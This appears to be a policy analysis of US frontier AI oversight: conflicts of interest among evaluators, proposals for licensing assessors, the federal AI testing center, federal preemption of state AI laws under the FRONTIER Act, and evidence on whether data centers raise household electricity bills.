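A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace it next year, which gives the evaluator a reason to favor the developer. It can do so without lying, by asking narrower questions or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities failed.

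The problem could be worse in AI because assessors would have so few customers. If four companies were large enough to need a licensed assessor, an assessor that earned the same amount from each would lose a quarter of its income by offending any one of them.

An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking a fee. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given METR access to models and tokens for running them. A developer can stop providing these and can also control what the public learns. Under the terms of the June evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

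METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a developer can control what outside testers publish. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to say that important evidence was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning for themselves.

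Although METR depends on developers for access, it concluded in a May review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that such an evaluator can publish an unwelcome verdict, but weaker evidence that commercial assessors would, since they would have more to lose.

### Licensing, assignment and guaranteed access

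Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would license assessors, write conflict-of-interest rules for them and have the power to revoke their licenses. This would keep out the worst assessors, but each developer would still hire its own, so it could look for the most lenient one with a license.

If the government assigned assessors instead, developers could not shop around. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this approach. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI assessments would be harder to recheck, since a judgment about safeguards can't be retaken like a pollution reading.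 The payment arrangement would be easy to copy by having developers pay a fixed fee into a fund they don't control.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified cyber assessments under Trump's June order. The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Defense Department funds these centers, so they would be much less independent of it than of AI companies.

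Licensing and assigning assessors accomplish little if the developer decides what the assessors see. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, covers independence, access and transparency, but developers don't have to accept it. A statute could give assessors a right to particular records and let them publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. The developer could still ask for trade secrets to be redacted, but a regulator would decide whether a passage qualified.

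### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside evaluators also need an AI company's employees to be willing to talk to them. OpenAI said it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

Korbak linked his dismissal to contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

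OpenAI denied that safety concerns were the reason, but it did not say exactly what the researchers had done, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company is entitled to stop its staff from leaking secrets, even to an evaluator it has hired.

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. A law could reduce that risk by specifying what employees may tell an assessor and barring companies from punishing them for it. The July FRONTIER Act has no such protection.

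### Which public body should be in charge?

Someone in government would have to license the assessors, read their reports and decide when to step in. The existing candidate is the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its new director lasted only days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

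CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A developer that barely qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend nearly $10 million on AI development every day. CAISSI also can't require a company to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary cooperation.

On November 8, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

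Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outsiders have little chance of noticing interference. The critics have the better argument until publication resumes.

The FRONTIER Act would give nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISSI. Critics say the July text barely creates the Under Secretary's office. The only provision for it is one line in the definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The sponsors' June draft would have given similar duties to the director of CAISSI, then called CAISI, along with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. The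 July bill authorizes no budget and includes no special hiring powers.

The Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write the main rules while also finding staff. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation. A company facing a penalty could argue in court that the Constitution requires confirmation for someone with so much power.

| Body | Status in early December 2026 | Who appoints its head | Funding and staff | Legal authority |
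|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Operating, with an acting director | Commerce Department | $10 million a year; small staff, with recent departures | Tests models by agreement with companies |
| Office of AI Security | In the FRONTIER Act, introduced July 23, 2026 | Secretary of Commerce, without Senate confirmation | No budget authorized; very limited fees; no special hiring powers | Would write rules, license assessors and receive incident reports |
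| Separate agency | Favored by El-Sayed; no bill yet | For a bill to decide | For a bill to decide | Would police AI companies |

El-Sayed's independent agency could avoid some of these problems. Congress usually puts such an agency under a commission whose members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with fixed terms and a limit on how many can belong to one party. The agency could also have its own income. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they can't switch to another regulator if they dislike an inspection.

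But a commission's design doesn't fully protect it from a president. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific kinds of misconduct or neglect. A new agency would also take years to build. If Congress wants competent testers sooner, it could give CAISSI the money and hiring powers from the June draft and require it to publish its findings.

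## Should federal law override state AI laws?

If Congress puts a federal body in charge of frontier models, it must also decide whether states may keep regulating the same companies. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress can override, or preempt, such laws by setting either a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them.

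A ceiling stops states from adding to the federal rules. For example, Congress sets the health warnings on cigarette packs, and states can't require different ones. A floor is a federal minimum that lets states require more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and California's is more than twice as high. Under either approach, a company can still do more than the law requires.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Trahan, would stop states from going beyond federal requirements for three kinds of duties. Her November update would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, as would the SAFE AI Act.

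### From a moratorium to a bargain

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans softened the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the ban's main champion, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The ban would also have blocked state rules without creating any federal ones, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that barred states from going beyond substantive federal requirements.

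Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11, he signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considers too burdensome.

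The task force's legal position is difficult because it has no federal AI statute to enforce. Its lawyers have to argue that a state law conflicts with an older federal law or with the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a trade argument of this kind against California's rules on pork from other states. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a victory there would not necessarily help against the three frontier laws.

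Jung, who works at the free-market group TechFreedom, concluded in June that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Obernolte and Trahan had just proposed one, the Great American AI Act, which would have given companies relief from some state laws in return for accepting federal duties.

### How the text changed between June and November

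The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* names two California laws the draft would have overridden. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. SB 942, which the draft would have overridden only in part, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems make. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, along with product liability claims.

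The same document says the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have lost much of their power to enforce or improve their own versions, though their attorneys general could have enforced the new national standards. According to DLA Piper, the draft could preempt all three laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the Illinois law in place.

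Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act is clearer about its targets. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks;
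- reports to government about safety incidents.

The July bill would therefore override fewer kinds of law than the June draft. AB 2013 and SB 942 would probably survive because neither is about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since whistleblowing isn't on the list, and the July bill offers whistleblowers no protection of its own. In an endorsement circulated by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, cited the narrower preemption as a reason for confidence in the bill.

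But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so the July ceiling would last until Congress repealed it. In June, Trahan's office had defended the limit as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. AI rules go out of date quickly, and a permanent ceiling would make Congress the only legislature able to update them, even though it has been slow to write any.

In November, Trahan changed her bill so that federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. This removed the clearest difference between her bill and the SAFE AI Act. The full texts of her update and the SAFE AI Act were not public in early December, so it's unclear how either would treat a state rule that conflicts with a federal one.

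### Problems in the July clause

Courts could read "new" to mean either obligations that go beyond the federal ones or obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes. On the second reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, contrary to what the sponsors intended. A summary from one sponsor's office might not persuade judges to reject that reading, because they start from the text of the statute.

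The House text would also block more state incident-reporting rules than its federal reporting duty would replace. States could not require any AI developer to report a safety incident involving any AI model, except under a general law such as one on data breaches. The federal duty would apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so neither the states nor the federal government could require AI-specific incident reports from developers of smaller models.

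Timing is a bigger problem. The ceiling would take effect at once, but several of the federal duties would not. Suppose the July bill became law on July 1, 2027:

| Duty | State enforcement ends | Federal duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents | July 1, 2027 | When the Commerce Department sets up a reporting channel, due by late December 2027 |
| Publishing a safety framework | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 |
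| Annual outside audit | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2028 |

For up to six months, a developer might have no working federal channel for reporting an escaped model, and no state could demand a report. For a year, the developer could take down its published safety framework without breaking this law. Most companies probably wouldn't, but the bill exists because voluntary promises are unreliable. Congress could fix this by overriding each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

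The July bill would override state law in one other place, by making licensed assessors immune from nearly all lawsuits, state or federal, over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct by the assessor. Few organizations might agree to assess models without some protection, but this protection is so wide that a merely careless assessor would owe victims nothing. Changing Section 9 from a ceiling to a floor would not affect this immunity.

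### One audit under each version

A California company with $1 billion in annual revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but not a very large one. It would therefore need an annual audit but not a licensed assessor.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a safety framework and describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require an annual audit. Each federal version would change that differently.

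| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit the company would owe | Could California require more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law alone | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | No annual audit under California law | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 4, 2026 | Federal audit | Not for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 23, 2026; lapses in January | Federal audit every year | No, with no end date |
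| FRONTIER Act, November update | Summary of November 19, 2026; full text to follow | Presumably the same federal audit, plus anything California adds | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of November 19, 2026 | Terms not announced, plus anything California adds | Yes |

California has no audit rule, so this company would currently pay the same audit fees whether federal law set a ceiling or a floor. But if the federal audits turned out to be superficial, a floor would let state legislators require, for instance, that auditors interview staff without managers present. Under the July version, legislators could only ask Congress to act.

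The cost of a federal floor would depend less on the number of states that add rules than on how much those rules overlap. Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue pays $2 million a year for the federal audit, and ten states each require their own. If each state audit repeats all the work, the company pays a total of $22 million a year, or 2.2 percent of its revenue. If auditors can reuse 80 percent of the federal work for each state, it pays $6 million, or 0.6 percent.

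### The case for one set of duties

A company trains a model once and sells it across the country. It can't easily build a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone. If California required a three-month safety review before release, the company would have to delay the model everywhere or release it later in California, the largest state market. If it delayed the model everywhere, people in Ohio would be subject to a rule written by legislators they can't vote out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on SB 53, says that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance around the country and the world, and supporters of a national standard can cite that reach as the problem.

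Catastrophic risks are also national. An AI-designed pathogen released in Texas would spread to other states, and federal agencies have intelligence about foreign threats that state emergency offices lack. A single federal office that received every incident report could spot patterns more easily than several state offices with different forms and definitions. It would also need fewer technical experts in total, and governments struggle to hire them.

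In their summary of the July bill, its sponsors promised national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar argument for the June draft, that consistent standards would support innovation while leaving states in charge of how people use AI.

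So far, though, the three frontier laws form only a mild patchwork. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company that files within New York's 72 hours will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden on startups is also smaller than critics of state regulation often suggest, because California requires safety frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument about small firms is much stronger against AB 2013, which has no size threshold, but the July bill would probably leave that law in place.

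The July ceiling wouldn't create a single national market either. It covers only three subjects, so a state could apparently still require a kill switch or make developers strictly liable for harm. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes that businesses using AI would still need risk reviews, vendor records and incident plans even if Congress overrode state laws on AI development.

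### The case for leaving states free to act

In the United States, only states have put frontier-model duties into law, and Congress has borrowed heavily from them. Trahan's office said the June draft would make leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers national standards. The audit requirement appears to come from Illinois, since neither California nor New York requires an annual outside audit. If Congress had imposed a ceiling on state rules in 2025, the sponsors would have had much less to copy in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes state experiments as a possible blueprint for federal law.

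A ceiling also makes safety depend on whoever runs the federal government. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department could block the requirement for a licensed assessor by licensing nobody, and Section 9 would bar states from requiring their own outside verification. This is a good reason for Democrats to resist a ceiling while Trump is president. Republicans who worry about a future Democratic president could make a similar argument about states that want lighter rules, though a floor would not protect those states.

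In June, Trahan proposed joint enforcement, in which state attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", as her office put it. The July bill keeps this idea but limits it. A state attorney general could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a state case already under way would stop if the US attorney general filed a federal one. A federal official could therefore take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply. If the federal rules are weak, letting states enforce them would also not make them stronger.

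Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That is a fair description of the draft's effect on state frontier laws, but it omits that people in the 47 states without one would gain rights to information that only federal law would guarantee them.

A floor also has a weakness, which is that it settles conflicts between federal and state law but not between the laws of two states. If one state required companies to publish an audit in full and another required them to keep security details secret, a company might be unable to obey both. Congress could handle this with something milder than a ceiling. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A federal law could encourage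 every state to do the same, so that a company could file one report or one audit everywhere. California legislators also see the appeal of uniformity, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

### What the White House and the industry want in return

The White House wants to replace state AI laws with light federal rules. Trump's December order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that made preemption a clear priority, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. It is offering Democrats some kind of federal standard, but they would gain little from one that requires less than California already does.

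OpenAI's June blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would add fairly little burden for OpenAI, which already has to follow SB 53, and it could spare the company from stricter state laws later if Congress also set a ceiling. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so the largest developers can evidently tolerate some state regulation. A ceiling would mostly benefit them by protecting them from future laws.

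Trahan's change in November removes what companies would have gained from the bargain. Under the July bill, they would have accepted audits, outside assessment and emergency orders in exchange for freedom from state rules on the same subjects. Under a floor, they would take on the federal duties and still have to follow the state rules. From January, Trahan's party will have the votes to pass a floor in the House without Republican help, which probably explains part of the change, but it won't have 60 votes in the Senate.

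Obernolte does not appear to have said publicly whether he accepts the floor. He and Trahan wrote jointly in June about the need for uniformity, and in July he was the lead sponsor of a bill with a ceiling, so accepting the floor would mean giving up a position he had argued for twice. The positions of the other two Republican sponsors, Franklin and Houchin, are just as unclear. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Democrats will control the next version.

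Some Republicans support a floor. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. According to Reed Smith, Blackburn's March draft would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it, although its full title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Blackburn also led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025. Two Republicans aren't a majority of the party, but their positions show that it is less united behind a ceiling than Trump's statements suggest.

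A compromise could keep parts of both approaches. Congress could set a ceiling only on paperwork, such as the format and deadline of incident reports, and a floor on the substance of safety rules. It could also bring back the three-year limit, which would give companies a period of stability and return powers to the states if Congress let the rules become outdated. Either would be easier to defend than a permanent ceiling that took effect before the federal rules did. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. A floor would fit that prediction, because it would set a federal standard and still let states pass stricter laws.

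### Measuring the cost of several state laws

There is little direct evidence of what it costs to comply with frontier AI laws, though both sides make confident claims about it. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, estimated that a patchwork of 50 state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. Most of those laws did not exist, and the estimate covered nearly every kind of business. Laws that apply to a handful of very large developers would cost far less in total.

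The case for a federal ceiling depends on the extra cost of each additional state law, because a company has to pay for safety work under any version. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have spent a year complying with California's SB 53. Congress could measure the extra cost by asking each company how many staff hours and how much money New York's rules added, and how much of that work repeated what California required. The case for a ceiling is weak if the second law adds 5 percent to the cost, and much stronger if it adds 80 percent and most of the work is duplication.

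Companies have an incentive to exaggerate these figures, so Congress should ask for time records and invoices and have its own auditors check them. It would also need to separate duplication from new safety work. Filling out the same form twice is a waste of money, but a test that federal law doesn't require may be worth paying for.

Evidence about the benefits of state laws is just as important. California's emergency office must publish annual summaries of incident reports starting in January 2027. Reports of serious incidents that federal officials hadn't heard about would be a strong argument for keeping state laws. A small number of reports would be harder to interpret, since under SB 53 a loss of control counts only when it causes death or injury. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while more demanding bills failed.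 If that pattern continues, state laws will cost companies little but may not make them much safer.

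## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Many Democrats want data centers to cover their own costs because they believe households are already paying for them. The evidence for this is strong in the mid-Atlantic and mixed elsewhere in the country.

### Prices and demand in 2026

US households paid an average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026, 4.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to a preliminary federal figure reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, 900 kilowatt-hours would have cost a household about $165, nearly $8 more than in July 2025.

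Household electricity rates have risen by 33 percent since 2019, according to the trade publication Utility Dive's account of a July 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Much of that increase was inflation. After adjusting for it, the average price for all customers was only 3 percent higher. But in 2025 household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026).

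Data centers' share of US electricity use grew from 1.9 percent in 2018 to about 4.5 percent in 2024. The largest centers alone used almost 2 percent in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S* (2026). Berkeley Lab projects that all data centers together will use 11.8 percent in 2030, but its scenarios range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

Utilities' forecasts have changed even more. In 2021 they expected peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. By 2024 they expected 166 gigawatts, about 90 of them for data centers. Some of that demand may never arrive, because developers often approach several utilities about the same project.

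### The capacity auctions in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from the capacity auctions in PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people. The price of keeping power plants available rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The price has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, and would have been higher without temporary price caps.

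Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, estimates what the auctions would have cost without existing and forecast data centers. It attributes 38 percent of the charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers, or $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion, BTW Media reports. Over the last four auctions combined, it attributes 46 percent of the charges to them, or $29.4 billion.

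PJM's customers use roughly 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Spread evenly over that usage, $6.3 billion would add about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $7 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Data centers pay part of the total. Households may pay more than an even share because they use a lot of power on hot afternoons, when the grid needs the most capacity.

The caps also keep prices from fully reflecting the scarcity. The monitor estimated that the auction before the latest one would have cost $9.9 billion more without its cap, according to Utility Dive.

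The monitor's calculation shows how much customers would save if the data centers disappeared, but that doesn't mean data centers are 46 percent to blame. When supply is tight, removing any large block of demand or adding power plants lowers the price a lot. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to both a surge in data-center demand and supply-chain problems. New Jersey's investigators add that uncertainty about future demand and about PJM's own rules has discouraged companies from building plants.

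It is fair to count data centers that don't exist yet, because customers pay for the capacity they are expected to need. If a developer cancels a project after the auction, households have still paid for that capacity.

Most of these charges have also not yet reached households. The first high price took effect in June 2025, and the price set in the July 2026 auction will apply from June 2028 to May 2029. That auction bought 6,831 megawatts less than PJM's reliability requirement (PJM 2026), so there is little reason to expect much lower prices soon. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM scheduled its next auction for December 2026.

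### Studies of the whole country

National estimates are smaller, and they differ on whether data centers raise or lower prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that data centers had raised wholesale prices, even in regions with few of them. Two other working papers found small increases in what utilities charge households: one from MIT, described by EconoTimes, and one from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, described in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). By contrast, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that data centers had lowered household prices.

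| Study | Method | Place and period | Estimated effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Hourly model of which power plants run | 23 US wholesale markets, up to 2025 | Wholesale prices up 6.9%; up 15% in northern Virginia |
| MIT paper | Analysis of utility prices after data centers arrive | US utilities, 2010–2024 | Household prices up 2.1% |
| Harvard and Penn paper | Actual prices against an estimate of prices without 385 data centers | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | Household prices up $1.70 per megawatt-hour; industrial prices up $5.40 |
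| Watten and colleagues | Comparison of states, using old highway plans to isolate the effect | US states, 2015–2024 | Household prices down 3.5% for each doubling of data-center capacity |

Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices, because households also pay for power lines and other costs. The Dallas researchers estimate that energy makes up roughly half of a typical retail price, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can't avoid is quietly surging*. If utilities passed on the whole 6.9 percent wholesale increase, bills would therefore rise by about 3.5 percent.

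Their forecast for 2028 deserves less confidence. The researchers' preferred estimate was once a 20 to 30 percent rise in the cost of generating power, but their October revision puts the effect on wholesale prices at 12.3 percent. Their estimate of the increase so far was between 3 and 5 percent in an earlier version of *Processing Power* and has since gone up. Such large changes within a few months suggest that the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

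The Harvard and Penn estimate comes to $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 percent of the rise in household prices over the period. The researchers found no discernible increase from data centers owned by the largest technology companies, but did find one from "colocation" centers, which rent space to other businesses. This may be because the largest companies negotiate contracts that cover more of the cost of serving them, though the result doesn't prove it. One of the three researchers was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, as Harvard disclosed.

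Developers prefer places with cheap power, so a simple comparison could suggest that data centers don't raise prices just because they were built in states where prices were already rising slowly. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers for reasons that have little to do with electricity prices.

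The highway method works only if highways have no connection to electricity prices except through data centers, after controlling for population, economic output and region. States with a lot of highway tend to be large, and large states may have different grids and more cheap wind power. Without this method, the comparisons within states and regions showed effects close to zero.

The researchers also say that data-center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered household prices by about 6 percent. That figure applies their estimate for the whole decade to those five years. Their separate estimate for those years is half as large, which would make the reduction a little under 3 percent. The study is good evidence that data centers did not greatly raise average state prices before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices. Watten and Blanford work for the Electric Power Research Institute,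 which gets much of its money from utilities, and utilities benefit from new demand.

### Other reasons for higher bills

Utilities are spending heavily to replace old equipment. About 70 percent of US transmission lines are at least 25 years old. Annual investment in local poles and wires rose 160 percent between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Most of that money went to replacing and strengthening existing systems rather than extending them to new areas.

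Storms and fires can add more to a bill than data centers do in any national estimate. Repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost the average Central Maine Power customer about $20 a month. In California, wildfire spending adds roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than a fifth of the average US household price.

Natural gas prices also affect bills, because gas produces 43 percent of US electricity. Utilities usually pass on a price rise faster than a fall. State policy can also raise rates. California's payments to homes with rooftop solar panels may add as much as 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to everyone else's rates, because utilities have to recover the same grid costs from fewer sales.

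These causes help explain why the states with the most data centers don't always have the fastest-rising bills. Household prices rose most in California, where data centers grew slowly relative to demand. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity, prices rose at close to the average rate through 2024. But the state legislature's audit commission warned that year that data centers could raise future household bills unless Virginia changed how it sets rates, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026).

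### How a new data center can lower or raise a bill

A new customer lowers the average price of electricity if serving it costs less than the current average, and raises the average if serving it costs more.

As an illustration, suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $1 billion, and buys power at $50 per megawatt-hour. A data center adds 1 million megawatt-hours of annual demand, about what a 114-megawatt facility uses when it runs around the clock. In the first case, the utility has spare capacity and needs only $20 million a year of new equipment. In the second, it needs $100 million a year, and the extra demand raises the market price of power to $60 per megawatt-hour.

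| | Before the data center | With spare capacity | With scarce capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $1,000 million | $1,020 million | $1,100 million |
| Power purchases | $500 million | $550 million | $660 million |
| Total cost | $1,500 million | $1,570 million | $1,760 million |
| Average cost per megawatt-hour | $150 | $143 | $160 |
| Yearly bill for a household using 10 megawatt-hours | $1,500 | $1,427 | $1,600 |

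When there is spare capacity, the data center adds $70 million to the utility's costs, and the household saves $73 a year. When there isn't, the data center adds $260 million, and the household pays $100 more a year.

The table assumes that everyone pays the same rate, but large customers often negotiate their rates. With spare capacity, the data center costs $70 per megawatt-hour to serve. If it paid only $60, other customers would cover the remaining $10 million, and the household's bill would rise by $10 even though the average price had fallen.

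If capacity is scarce, the household would pay the same extra $100 even if the data center paid for its own power and all $100 million of new equipment, because the market price would still be $10 higher.

In some cases, data centers save households money. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It estimated that a typical 100-megawatt center paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Shared among a million households, that would be $3.40 each. The study also estimated that each gigawatt of new data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent at the California utility PG&E, whose grid runs at 45 percent of its capacity.

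### Why the findings differ by place and year

Berkeley Lab found that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. This would be likely if many utilities had spare grid capacity. The PJM region was an exception, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of the evidence by the consultancy E3. Demand there outgrew the supply of power plants.

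The Harvard and Penn study found smaller effects on households at utilities that already used more of their infrastructure, the opposite of what the example above would suggest, so spare capacity doesn't explain everything. The effects were also smaller at utilities with experience serving large industrial customers, so knowing how to write contracts may matter as much as having spare capacity.

Higher wholesale prices also affect some households more than others. Where a utility owns its power plants, customers mainly pay what those plants cost to build and run. In states that have opened power generation to competition, such as New Jersey and Maryland, the market price affects what households pay for most of their power. Consistent with this, the MIT researchers found larger effects in states with deregulated generation and no increase among cooperatives.

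Local wholesale prices can overstate the effect on household bills. Congestion costs at points on California's grid near new data centers rose by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That increase is about 1 percent of the average US household electricity price, and a utility spreads the cost over its whole territory.

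The biggest difference is in the years studied. The MIT researchers and Watten and colleagues used data that end in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices took effect, so their results don't contradict the monitor's estimates. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could make new supply more expensive than old supply, which would reverse the savings they found. In a shorter brief on the study, they add that much larger AI data centers could push the grid into that situation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* defends data centers with similar historical evidence but concedes that the pattern might not hold in the future.

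### Where federal protection would help most

The case for federal protection is strongest in the PJM states that rely on competitive power markets. New Jersey's regulators can set terms for data centers in their own state, but they can't stop one in Virginia from raising the auction price that New Jersey households pay. FERC oversees those auctions. A similar case could arise in other regional markets that run short of power.

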